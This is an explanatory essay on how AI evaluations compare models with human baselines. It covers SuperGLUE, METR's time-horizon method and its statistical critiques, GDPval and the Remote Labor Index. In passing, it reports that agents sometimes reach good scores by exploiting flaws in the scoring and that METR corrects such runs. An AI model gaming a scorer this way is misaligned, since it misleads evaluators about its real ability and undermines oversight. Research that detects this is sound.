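# Realistic Settings and Human Performance Baselines in Evaluating AI Systems

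## What a human baseline and a realistic task are

AI evaluation is the practice of giving an AI system tasks under known conditions and scoring the results. Companies evaluate their models before release, governments and outside researchers check them for dangerous abilities, and buyers use published scores to choose between products. Most of these scores come from benchmarks. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) defines a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand for a phenomenon of interest. In GSM8K, for example, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer grade-school word problems, and the metric is whether the final answer exactly matches the answer key.

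A model that scores 70% on a benchmark could be well above or well below human performance, depending on the test. *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) gives estimates of human performance on a collection of English-language tests. People score 100% at working out whether a pronoun refers to a given noun, 80% at deciding whether a word has the same sense in two sentences, and 51.9% on a reading test that gives credit only for judging every candidate answer to a question correctly. A model that scored 70% on all three would trail people by 30 points on the first and 10 on the second, and lead them by about 18 on the third.

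It is also unclear what kinds of items the 70% covers. Tedeschi, Bos and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, point out that overall accuracy is a weighted average over easy and hard items, so whoever assembles the test can change the score by changing the mix. The source of the items also matters. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that forbids calculators and so uses numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A model's score on that exam would not predict how well it does with larger numbers.

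### The terms

A human baseline is the measured performance of a described group of people on the same tasks a model is given. A baseliner is a person who attempts the tasks to provide that measurement. The description matters because "human performance" might otherwise mean the performance of specialists with reference materials or of untrained people with very little time. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risk, asks developers to state the number of participants, their qualifications, how the developers recruited them, what resources they could use, and any differences between their test and the model's.

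Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Ecological validity is the degree to which its tasks and conditions resemble those in which someone will apply the result. A test can have one without the other. A set of long multiplications may measure arithmetic very well but resemble nothing that anyone does at work. An hour of real office work is realistic, but it draws on reading, planning and arithmetic together, so a poor result does not show which of them caused it.

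A realistic task has high ecological validity, and it is realistic only for a particular use. In *Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations*, Choong, Greene and colleagues (2026) ask practitioners to specify that use before anyone writes a test: the sector, the job, the people who use the system or are affected by it, the intended outcomes, the possible harms and benefits, and the measures of success. They suspect that unrealistic test scenarios explain at least part of the gap between good laboratory results and disappointing ones in deployment. Published evidence for this is limited, and they say the most compelling examples come up in panels at practitioners' workshops and seldom reach the research literature.

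An agent is a model that acts over many steps with tools such as a terminal or browser. A scaffold is the software around the model that gives it those tools, along with memory and repeated turns. An agent's score depends on both the model and the scaffold, so the same model may do better or worse in a different scaffold.

### Four forms of comparison

Researchers compare AI systems with people in four main ways. Writing a credit memo, the document a bank uses to decide on a loan, can illustrate all four. It is one of the uses of AI that financial specialists named to Choong and colleagues.

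The simplest way to compare people with a model is to measure their accuracy on the same items. A researcher turns loan files into questions with known answers, gives them to both analysts and the model, and reports the percentage each answered correctly. In benchmark papers, human performance usually means this kind of accuracy, but not every paper reports it. *HumanVQA* (2026) counted a human baseline in 49 of 101 reports on benchmarks that pair images with text.

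In a comparison by time, researchers record how long each task takes people, then test which tasks the model can finish. For example, one memo might take an analyst twenty minutes and another a full day. One such measure is the 50% time horizon, which is the human completion time of tasks that a model is predicted to have a 50% chance of completing.

In a blind preference test, an experienced loan officer reads two memos on the same file, one by an analyst and one by the model, and picks the better one without knowing who wrote each. The result is the share of pairs in which the officer prefers the model's memo. This method needs no answer key, so it suits work that has many acceptable versions, but the result depends on the officer's judgment.

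An uplift study compares people who are allowed to use AI with people who aren't, on the same tasks. The bank would give the model to a randomly chosen half of its analysts and see whether they write better memos, or write them faster, than the other half. This measures how the model affects people's work, without comparing the model's own performance to theirs.

The four can disagree. A model could lose nearly every blind comparison and still save analysts an hour by producing a first draft. It could also beat them on factual questions but slow them down because they feel obliged to check whatever it writes.

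### The single human score: SQuAD, GLUE and SuperGLUE

For several years, language researchers relied on accuracy alone and represented human performance with a single number. An early and influential example is the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, introduced in *SQuAD*. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) had crowd workers, people paid for small tasks online, write more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, each answered by a stretch of text in the paragraph. To estimate human performance, they collected at least two further answers to each test question and measured how well the workers agreed. Humans scored 86.8% on F1, a measure of the overlap between two answers, and their best model scored 51.0%.

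Estimates of human performance on SQuAD also varied. *NewsQA* (2016) gives the SQuAD team's figure as 90.5% and reports 80.7% using a different method on the same dataset. The human baseline that models eventually had to beat was 91.2%. According to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), they beat it in September 2018, after 25 months, and took only 10 months to beat the human baseline on SQuAD 2.0, a harder version in which some questions have no answer.

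GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation) followed in 2018 and averaged nine tasks into one score. Its human baseline comes from *Human vs. Muppet* (Nangia and Bowman, 2019). Crowd workers received short instructions and 20 practice examples per task. Five workers then labeled each test item, and the majority answer counted. People scored 87.1, and the best model of May 2019 scored 83.9. By early July, a newer model had reached 88.4.

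Nangia and Bowman called their estimate conservative, and not only because they used non-experts. On one task, judging whether two questions mean the same, the models had trained on 364,000 examples, while the workers had seen 20 and had instructions that did not quite match how the dataset's makers had labelled it. Part of the apparent human error was evidently disagreement about what the task was. When the researchers kept only the items on which all five workers agreed, the human score rose to 93.7. On the same items, the score of BERT, the Google model behind much of the progress on GLUE, rose from 80.5 to 83.5.

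Wang and colleagues designed SuperGLUE to stay difficult for longer than GLUE. They chose eight tasks that most college-educated English speakers could do but existing models could not. Their best model scored 71.5, compared with 89.8 for people, and they expected the gap to be hard to close. Models closed it in about a year and a half. *DeBERTa* (2020) reports that a single Microsoft model reached 89.9 on 29 December 2020 and that a combination of several models had 90.3 a week later.

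Although the combined system had the higher average, it was ahead of people on only three of the eight tasks and behind on five. Most of its advantage came from the strict reading test on which people had scored 51.9%; without that task, people would have led by about 0.7 points. The choice of tasks can therefore determine whether people or the system has the higher average. *How not to Lie with a Benchmark* (2021) puts people ahead, 88.7 to 87.6. It uses a geometric mean, which penalises uneven results, and includes two diagnostic tests that the official score leaves out. The diagnostic tests reverse the order, since the model still leads on the geometric mean of the eight official tasks.

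### Why passing the human score settled little

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) describes how GLUE and SuperGLUE, which their creators had presented as tests of general-purpose language understanding, became the field's general marker of progress. Even so, few researchers announced in early 2021 that machines now understood English. The DeBERTa paper calls the result a milestone but states that the model is "by no means reaching the human-level intelligence of NLU" (natural-language understanding).

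The main reason was evidence that models could answer correctly in ways that had little to do with comprehension. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, added a sentence to SQuAD paragraphs that was designed to distract models without changing the correct answer or misleading a human reader. The average score of sixteen published models fell from 75% to 36%. Mitchell and Krakauer (2022), in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, describe a similar case. BERT did nearly as well as people on a test of picking the statement that fits an argument, but words such as "not" in the statements helped to predict the answer. Once researchers removed these cues from the dataset, BERT did about as well as guessing.

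Such shortcuts weaken the human comparison. In the later essay *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, Mitchell argues that a test with good construct validity for people can lose it when given to a machine, because the test rests on assumptions about how people solve problems. For example, a person who passes a licensing exam has probably not absorbed millions of similar questions beforehand, but a language model may have. Equal scores can therefore reflect quite different abilities, and adding more baseliners would not fix this.

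The comparison was also unfair, mostly to people. Tedeschi and colleagues found that on nearly all SuperGLUE tasks, people had answered only a sample of the items that models had to answer. On one yes-or-no reading task, they answered 100 questions, about 3% of the test. Some human scores were majority votes and others were plain averages. The answer keys also contained errors, which a model can learn to reproduce from its training data but a careful reader cannot. Tedeschi and colleagues conclude that there was no real evidence that language models were superhuman, and no evidence for the opposite either. That seems right, since flaws in the comparison don't show that people are better.

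Many NLP researchers doubted the benchmarks, but there was no consensus that machines could never understand language. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022) surveyed people in the field and found that 51% agreed that a model trained only on text could in principle understand language in some non-trivial sense. Only 36% thought that text-only tests could measure such understanding.

### How closely benchmarks resemble real use

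SQuAD and its successors are a small, old sample. Bean and colleagues' study of the wider field is the most systematic account of how language-model benchmarks relate to the abilities they are supposed to measure. They started with 46,114 articles from leading conferences on machine learning and language processing between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search left 2,189, and a language model screened out those plainly off topic. Twenty-nine experts read the remaining 522 and kept 445, each presenting a new or substantially changed benchmark. A reviewer filled in a questionnaire on each article, covering what the benchmark claimed to measure, where its tasks came from, how it scored answers and what its authors concluded.

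Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, such as writing a database query to answer a question put in plain language. About a third used partly real ones, for instance shopping requests collected from real people but carried out on a mock website. Exam-style questions and the like appeared in 36.9%. The largest group, 40.7%, used constructed tasks, such as fictional conversations followed by questions about what each speaker believes, and 28.5% used nothing else. (The categories overlap, since one benchmark may mix several kinds of task.)

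Human baselines were in the minority too, at 32.4%. Only 16% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so readers of most of them cannot tell whether a one- or two-point lead is more than noise. A little over half included some argument that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to.

Only 23 of the reviewed benchmarks, about one in twenty, compared their results with those from a more realistic setting. A medical benchmark could do this by comparing a model's marks on exam questions with its usefulness to doctors in practice. The review's headline figure for such comparisons is higher, at 31.2% of benchmarks, but according to the detailed codebook, that total consists mostly of 119 benchmarks that the reviewers judged to be realistic already.

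These percentages are somewhat uncertain because they rest on reviewers' judgments. Two reviewers coded 46 of the articles independently, and their agreement, corrected for chance, averaged 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The sample also ends in 2024 and omits benchmarks that companies release without a conference paper. Still, the shortage of realistic tasks is too large for coding errors to explain.

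Researchers have tried four ways to make scores more meaningful. Some rate tasks by how long they take skilled people and report how long a task a model can complete. Others take work from actual professions and have practitioners grade the model's output, often alongside a human expert's version. A third group thinks the effect on people is what matters, and runs experiments in which only some participants are allowed to use AI. A fourth defends controlled tests without any human comparison, arguing that they are cheap to repeat and can isolate a single ability.

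## Measuring AI by the time a task takes people

METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, rates tasks by how long they take skilled people and uses those times to estimate models' 50% time horizons. Its chart of these horizons against models' release dates is among the best-known pieces of evidence on how fast AI is improving.

### The case for human time

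Most benchmarks cover only a narrow range of ability. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) point out that models now reach the top of individual benchmarks so quickly that there is no good way to compare GPT-2 (2019) with Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025). Claude would make almost no mistakes on a test easy enough for GPT-2 to get some answers right, and GPT-2 would score close to zero on a test that challenges Claude. Measuring how much AI improved between the two models requires judging how much harder one test is than the other, which the percentage scores don't show.

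Human time puts both tests on one scale. One of the shortest tasks in METR's collection, picking out which of four files is a shell script, takes a person about three seconds. Finding a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes. Writing a script that converts data into a new format, with the rules worked out from examples, takes 56 minutes, and making a tool for testing trading strategies run thirty times faster takes eight hours. On this scale, Kwa and colleagues put GPT-2's horizon at two seconds and that of o3, an OpenAI model from April 2025, at 110 minutes, figures that even a reader who has never written code can understand.

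The Epoch Capabilities Index is another way to compare models across many years. It combines results from a large number of benchmarks into one score. The drawback of combining so many tests is that the index's units have no meaning outside it, as Nguyen and Fithian (2026) observe in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*.

Human time is a good unit only if it is related to how hard a task is for AI. The two don't always match, since multiplying two twenty-digit numbers by hand takes a while and a computer does it instantly. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) argues that agents usually have the skills and knowledge for single steps but have more trouble stringing many steps together, so longer tasks, which have more steps, should be harder for them. The paper's data fit this well. The logarithm of human time accounted for about 80% of the variation in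 success rates averaged over all the models tested.

METR also argues that the trend can be right even if the individual horizons are wrong. If every human time were twice what it should be, every model's horizon would be too, but the rate of growth would stay the same. Kwa and colleagues say that even if their measurements are off by a factor of ten, the trend implies that in under a decade agents will be able to do a large fraction of the software tasks that now take people days or weeks. The rate of growth is arguably the most useful thing to know for an organisation that wants early warning of dangerous abilities.

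### RE-Bench and HCAST

The longer tasks come from two collections that METR built. RE-Bench has seven open-ended problems in machine-learning research engineering, such as making a computation on a graphics chip run faster, each meant to occupy an expert for eight hours. Wijk and colleagues (2024), who introduced it, collected 71 eight-hour attempts from 61 experts. Each attempt gets a score rather than a pass or fail, so they could compare people and agents at different time budgets.

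With two hours per problem, the best agents of late 2024 scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with a total of 32 hours, spread over several attempts, they scored about twice as high as the best agent. Those agents ran on models that are now two years old, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems. They do show that whether AI outperforms human experts can depend on how much time each is given.

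HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) is larger and more varied. It has 189 tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, and people spent more than 1,500 hours in total on 563 attempts at them (Rein et al., 2025).

For the first time-horizon study, Kwa and colleagues used 97 HCAST tasks, which take people between one minute and 30 hours, and all seven RE-Bench tasks. Since pre-2023 models could do almost none of these, they added 66 new tasks that take between one and 30 seconds. The baseliners were professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average. They made over 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours.

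People succeeded in 286 of their 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, or just over half, and in 236 of 249 attempts at the very short tasks. The researchers had no usable human measurement for 21 of the HCAST tasks, so they estimated those times themselves.

People and agents worked under nearly the same conditions, with the same instructions, submission method and scoring program. METR asked the people to finish as quickly as they could. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks are self-contained so that they are fair to both sides. A two-hour task is therefore one that a low-context person, such as a new hire or a freelance contractor, could complete in two hours. Someone who already knew the project would often need much less time. On METR's own code, outside contractors took several times as long as the maintainers.

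### From human times to a time horizon

The first step is to give each task a single human time. METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts only, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than the ordinary average does. If one person finishes in 30 minutes and another in two hours, the geometric mean is one hour, while the ordinary average is 75 minutes. The exceptions are the seven RE-Bench tasks, which each count as eight hours.

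Next, each agent attempts each task several times, because the same model can succeed on one run and fail on another. The original study used about eight runs per task, and METR now uses six. METR counts each run as either a success or a failure. To succeed on HCAST, the agent must reach the target score that the baseliners were aiming for. On RE-Bench, it must match the average score that people reached in seven to nine hours. METR's reviewers also look for runs in which the agent got a good score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, and correct the result where necessary.

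The third step is to fit a curve to the successes and failures of each agent:

log(p/(1−p)) = α − β·log2(t)

Here t is the human time for a task and p is the probability that the agent completes it. The left-hand side is the natural logarithm of the odds of success, which is zero when success and failure are equally likely. α is higher for more capable agents, and β sets how fast the odds fall as tasks get longer. Because the formula uses the logarithm of time, going from one minute to two has the same effect on the odds as going from four hours to eight. Some tasks are close variants of each other, so METR gives each task in a large group of variants less weight in the fit.

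The last step is to find the t at which p is 0.5. The left-hand side is then zero, so log2(t) = α/β.

Suppose that α is 4.2 and β is 0.7, with t in minutes. Then log2(t) is 4.2/0.7 = 6, and the 50% horizon is 2 to the power of 6, or 64 minutes. For the 80% horizon, the odds are 0.8/0.2 = 4, and the natural logarithm of 4 is about 1.39. This gives log2(t) = (4.2 − 1.39)/0.7, or about 4, so the 80% horizon is about 16 minutes. The same curve gives a prediction for any other length:

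| Human time for the task | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|
| 16 minutes | 80% |
| 32 minutes | 67% |
| 64 minutes | 50% |
| 128 minutes | 33% |
| 256 minutes | 20% |

With β at 0.7, each doubling of the task's length roughly halves the odds of success. A larger β makes the curve steeper. An agent with α at 8.4 and β at 1.4 also has a 50% horizon of 64 minutes, but its 80% horizon is 32 minutes, so it is more reliable on half-hour tasks. For the models that Kwa and colleagues tested, the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon.

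To estimate the uncertainty, the researchers drew 10,000 random resamples of the task families, tasks and runs, and recalculated the horizons each time. They then plotted the logarithm of each frontier model's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line. The horizon had doubled every 207 days since 2019, or about every seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizon doubled at nearly the same rate.

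The growth rate is more certain than any single horizon. Tasks that take people the same time can differ a lot in how hard they are for models. If the collection happens to include ones that are easy for models, all the horizons come out too high together, so the slope of the line hardly changes.

This protection fails if the human times are wrong by different factors for short and long tasks. Kwa and colleagues may have found an example when they applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from open-source software projects. They again found exponential growth, but with a doubling time of around 70 days, about half of what their own tasks gave for models from 2024. They suggest that this is because SWE-bench's human times are estimates for engineers who know the code, and may be especially low for the easier problems. That would make the measured horizons of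 weaker models too short and the measured growth too fast.

### What a time horizon does not mean

A two-hour horizon means that the model can replace two hours of human labour with a 50% chance of success. Thomas Kwa wrote a note for METR in January 2026 to correct misreadings of the study, including the belief that such a model can work on its own for two hours. When agents complete a task, they are usually several times faster than people.

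A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that someone can hand over any task shorter than two hours. Kwa points out that some work is worth automating only if the success rate is above 98%, because mistakes are costly or hard to spot. METR can't measure horizons at that level. Measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 very different tasks at each length, nearly all of them free of faults. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could score above 98%, so every model's 99% horizon would come out as zero.

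Succeeding "half the time" on two-hour tasks could mean that a model completes half of them every time, or that it has an even chance on each one. METR's results fall in between. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who knew which tasks were in which group could delegate the first third with some confidence, but the horizon alone doesn't help to identify them.

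The numbers also apply only to the kinds of task that METR tests, which are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In follow-up work, METR found similar horizons for mathematics but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer through its visual interface, partly because models had trouble perceiving what was on the screen. Kwa put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. The method may not work at all for some kinds of task. OpenAI found no relation between a job's price and a model's success rate on SWE-Lancer, a collection of paid freelance programming jobs. Kwa doesn't know why, since the price ought to be a fair guide to the hours involved.

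It also isn't clear what a horizon of months or years would measure. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, since a thousand people could do them at the same time. A long task has to be one coherent piece of work, such as debugging a complicated system in which each fix reveals another problem. But most projects that take people months involve colleagues, and none of METR's tasks require a conversation with a person. Kwa asks whether an AI with a three-year horizon could do a three-year project with normal feedback from a manager, or with no help at all, and METR's tasks don't settle the question.

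Doubling the horizon also doesn't double the amount of work AI can take over. An agent that needs help half as often may need more help each time, because its remaining mistakes are more complicated.

Kwa still stands by the long-run growth rate, and most of the points above don't affect it, since they concern what a given horizon means for real work. METR's choice of tasks may be an exception. Like most benchmark makers, METR mainly builds tasks that models can't do yet but might manage in a year or two, and a computer has to be able to score them. AI companies train their models on large numbers of automatically scored tasks, so progress may be faster on METR's tasks than on work that is harder to score. The growth rate could therefore be misleading for that kind of work.

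### Longer horizons and wider error bars

By the end of 2025, the best models could do most of METR's tasks, and few of the remaining tasks were long enough to show the models' limits. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), released in January, expanded the collection from 170 tasks to 228. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, often because the instructions were confusing or the scoring was easy to exploit. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, though only five of those had a measured human completion time.

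METR then recalculated the horizons of 14 models. These are four of them, in minutes, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| Model | Original tasks | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

For these four models, the new estimates lie within the old intervals. The estimate for a later version of GPT-4 dropped from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, below its old interval. Estimates for the oldest models in the table fell or barely changed, while GPT-5's rose a lot, which made the trend steeper. The doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 for models released since 2023, and from 109 to 89 for those released since 2024. METR says this is probably because the new tasks have a slightly different mix of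 difficulty. A modest change in the tasks thus shortened the estimated doubling time by about a fifth.

More long tasks made the estimates for the best models more precise, but only for a short time. In March 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, says the interval is so wide because there are few very long tasks and the model could already do nearly everything else in the collection. In January, Cotra had forecast that the best horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours. By March that looked much too low, and the top of the interval was already far above it.

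In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that most of the tasks behind the original calculation had taken people eight hours or less. METR therefore needed much longer tasks.

On 20 November, it published results that included longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) evaluates public models on abilities that matter for speeding up AI research. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. This doubling time, about 110 days, is between the two that METR calculated in January for models since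 2023 and since 2024. The new collection also includes some tasks that require judgment, and models did worse on these.

If the one-week figure is right and the horizon keeps growing at the same rate, it would reach a month of work, or 167 hours, around the middle of 2027. Kwa and colleagues originally extrapolated that this would happen between mid-2028 and mid-2031. The one-week figure is rougher than the two-hour figure from 2025. Faisal gives no error bars for it, and most of the human times in the new collection are estimates.

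METR treated each human time as exact. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated METR's results with the uncertainty in those times included, and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves moved more. If the baseliners as a group were faster or slower than typical professionals by as much as individual baseliners differ from each other, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3. Counting the failed human attempts would raise the horizons.

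ErnestScribbler couldn't rule out that METR gave its harder tasks to stronger baseliners, which would bias the doubling time. The times for long tasks would then be too short compared with those for easy tasks, and horizons would appear to grow more slowly than they did. Kwa's note includes a related worry from a colleague, Tom Cunningham. Most of the long tasks have only estimated times, so a consistent error in those estimates could make METR misjudge how much progress sped up in 2025.

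### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

METR's formula assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount, and none of these checks address that assumption. In the example above, with β at 0.7, making a task ten times longer lowers the logarithm of the odds by about 2.3, whether the task goes from 3 minutes to 30 or from 30 minutes to five hours.

Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested the assumption on METR's public data, which covers 228 tasks and 26 AIs. They replaced log2(t) in the formula with f(log2(t)), where f is a curve that can bend but never slopes downward and is the same for all the AIs. If METR's assumption were correct, f would come out as a straight line.

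The curve relating how long tasks take people to how hard they are for AI is close to straight over most of the range, but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. In that stretch, tasks that take people longer are on average hardly any harder for AI, although individual tasks differ a good deal. A small improvement can therefore raise a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30. Going from 30 minutes to five hours requires a much larger improvement, even though both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

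Their curve also predicts results more accurately. Nguyen and Fithian divided the tasks into five groups, fitted their models on four and predicted the results on the fifth, repeating this until they had tested each group. They compared these predictions with those from a version of METR's formula in which all AIs have the same β. That version had done better than the original in nearly all their comparisons, but both of their models were more accurate than it on all 12 measures. For most individual AIs the difference is too small to be sure of, so the evidence comes from all 26 together.

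One of the two models also accounts for an AI's tendency to get the same result when it repeats a task. If runs were independent, as METR's formula implies, about 60% of the sets of runs would have been all successes or all failures, but 83% were. Six runs of one agent on one task therefore provide much less information than six runs on six different tasks.

The flat stretch mostly affects models with horizons between about 2 and 15 minutes, which date from the GPT-4 era. Some of Nguyen and Fithian's estimates for these models fall outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest models, their results are nearly the same as METR's. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

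Nguyen and Fithian's analysis gives each AI an overall ability score, based on how it did on every task, as well as a horizon. Their most surprising result is that these scores, after rescaling, match METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than the horizons from their own analysis do. METR's chart therefore seems to be a good record of general ability on its collection of tasks, even where the minutes on its axis are inaccurate.

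The curve is harder to predict for longer tasks. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the nearly straight line found so far should continue, and warn that f could become flat or steep again without METR's formula showing it. Their data stop at 30 hours, less than the working week that the best models reached in November.

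## Testing AI on real professional work

Most of METR's tasks are software problems that a computer can score. Other researchers take assignments from many professions and ask people to judge what the model produces. They want a score that shows whether an employer or client could use the result.

### Why use real work and human judges

Unlike most benchmark questions, requests at work often leave out information needed to complete them. A manager who asks for a budget may forget to mention the format, attach a dozen files when only three are relevant, and expect the result to follow unwritten conventions. Working out what the request calls for is part of the job, and a model that can answer any exam question on accounting may still be bad at it. A test built from actual assignments includes at least some of this difficulty, so its scores are better evidence of how well a model would perform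 at work.

Professional work is also hard to score automatically. A slide deck has no answer key, and even code that passes all its tests can be unfit to merge. One alternative is a rubric, a list of criteria that a grader uses to score open-ended work. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tried detailed rubrics for freelance projects and found that work could satisfy the criteria but still fall short of professional standards, especially in design. An experienced person can notice faults that the rubric doesn't cover.

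### GDPval: a model's work against an expert's

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is OpenAI's test of AI on work from 44 occupations. To choose the occupations, the researchers started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. In each sector, they chose the mainly digital occupations with the highest total earnings, usually five. An occupation counted as digital if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, with important and frequent tasks given more weight. The task lists came from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, and GPT-4o classified each task. People in the 44 occupations earn about $3 trillion a year in total.

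OpenAI then recruited professionals with at least four years' experience in these occupations, and 14 on average, to write tasks based on their own work. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and a deliverable, the finished work the expert produced. Other experts reviewed every task at least three times. The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation. A task takes an expert about seven hours on average, and a few take weeks.

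The published results come from 220 of these tasks, five per occupation. A grader from the same occupation read the request and the files, then ranked two or more deliverables without knowing which came from a person. Each comparison took more than an hour. Each model attempted every task three times and three graders judged each attempt, making nine comparisons per task for each model. The headline score is the share of comparisons in which the grader rated the model's work as good as or better than the expert's.

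At launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest score, 47.6%. It did especially well on layout and appearance, while OpenAI's GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. The win rate of OpenAI's models had risen from 12.5% for GPT-4o to 39.0% for GPT-5. All of these models are now more than a year old and several generations behind, so the launch scores are poor evidence of how well current AI performs.

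Two graders judging the same comparison agreed 71% of the time. Averaging over nearly 2,000 comparisons per model removes much of the noise, but random verdicts still pull a score toward 50%. If a fifth of the verdicts were effectively coin tosses, a model that deserved 30% would score 34%, making it look closer to the experts than it is. The grading also wasn't perfectly blind, because OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name.

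A more serious objection is that GDPval leaves out much of what makes real work difficult. Its requests contain the full context, and the model gets one attempt. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge this. As a test, they cut the requests to 42% of their original length on average, removing details such as where to find a number in the files or how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. But a professional can ask about an unclear request and revise the work after getting the client's feedback, and the model could do neither. Complete instructions make the test easier than real work, while the lack of feedback makes it harder, so it isn't clear whether one-shot scores are too high or too low.

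*TheAgentCompany* (2024) was an early attempt to restore interaction with other people to the task. It simulates a software company in which language models play the agent's colleagues, so the agent can ask them for information. The realism of these exchanges depends on how well the models imitate colleagues.

OpenAI chose GDPval's occupations, hired the experts and ran the comparisons. It also sells AI to the kinds of business that GDPval covers, so it has a commercial interest in a test that makes models look useful. The results don't seem to favour OpenAI over its competitors, since one of them came first, but the choice of tasks could still favour AI in general. GDPval excludes physical work, proprietary software, communication with other people and anything that relies heavily on tacit knowledge. Each exclusion has practical reasons, but together they probably raise the scores. OpenAI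 has published the requests and files for the 220 tasks, so outsiders can repeat the comparison with their own graders.

### The Remote Labor Index: would a client accept it?

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) consists of 240 freelance projects, such as animated advertisements, architectural plans, product designs and simple games. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, developed it with Scale AI, a company that supplies training data to AI developers. Most of the projects came from freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace, who sold the researchers examples of their past work for an average of $41 each. The researchers got others from people whose work they found elsewhere online, and they commissioned a few.

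Each project has a brief, the input files and the professional's deliverable. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200. The averages are much higher, at 28.9 hours and $633, because a few projects were very large. Altogether, the professionals charged about $144,000.

Evaluators open the AI's files next to the professional's and place the AI's work in one of three categories:

1. It doesn't satisfy the brief as well as the professional's work, or is so much worse that a reasonable client would not accept it.
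2. It satisfies the brief as well as the professional's work, and a reasonable client would accept it.
3. It meets the standard for category 2 and is better overall than the professional's work.

Three people evaluate each deliverable and the majority decides. The automation rate is the percentage of projects in category 2 or 3. This standard is stricter than client acceptance, because the AI must also satisfy the brief as well as a professional did. No category clearly covers work that is slightly worse than the professional's but that a client would still pay for.

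In October 2025, the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%. It completed $1,720 of the $144,000 worth of work. Across all agents, 46% of deliverables were of poor quality, 36% were incomplete and 18% included corrupted files. One brief was for an eight-minute video, and the agent delivered eight seconds. The successes were mostly in audio editing, image generation, report writing and data visualisation.

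Progress was slow at first. The best rate was still 4.17% in June 2026, when Udari Madhushani Sehwag of Scale AI said in Human Resources Director's *Your AI agent isn't as capable as you think, research finds* (2026) that a rapid jump was unlikely. Within a month, GPT-5.5 had reached 6.3%, Claude Opus 4.8 had reached 8.3% and Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, or 38 of the 240 projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. A figure of 16.1% for Fable 5 also circulated, but it covered only the 218 projects that evaluators had judged by then, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report. Newer models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, have come out since.

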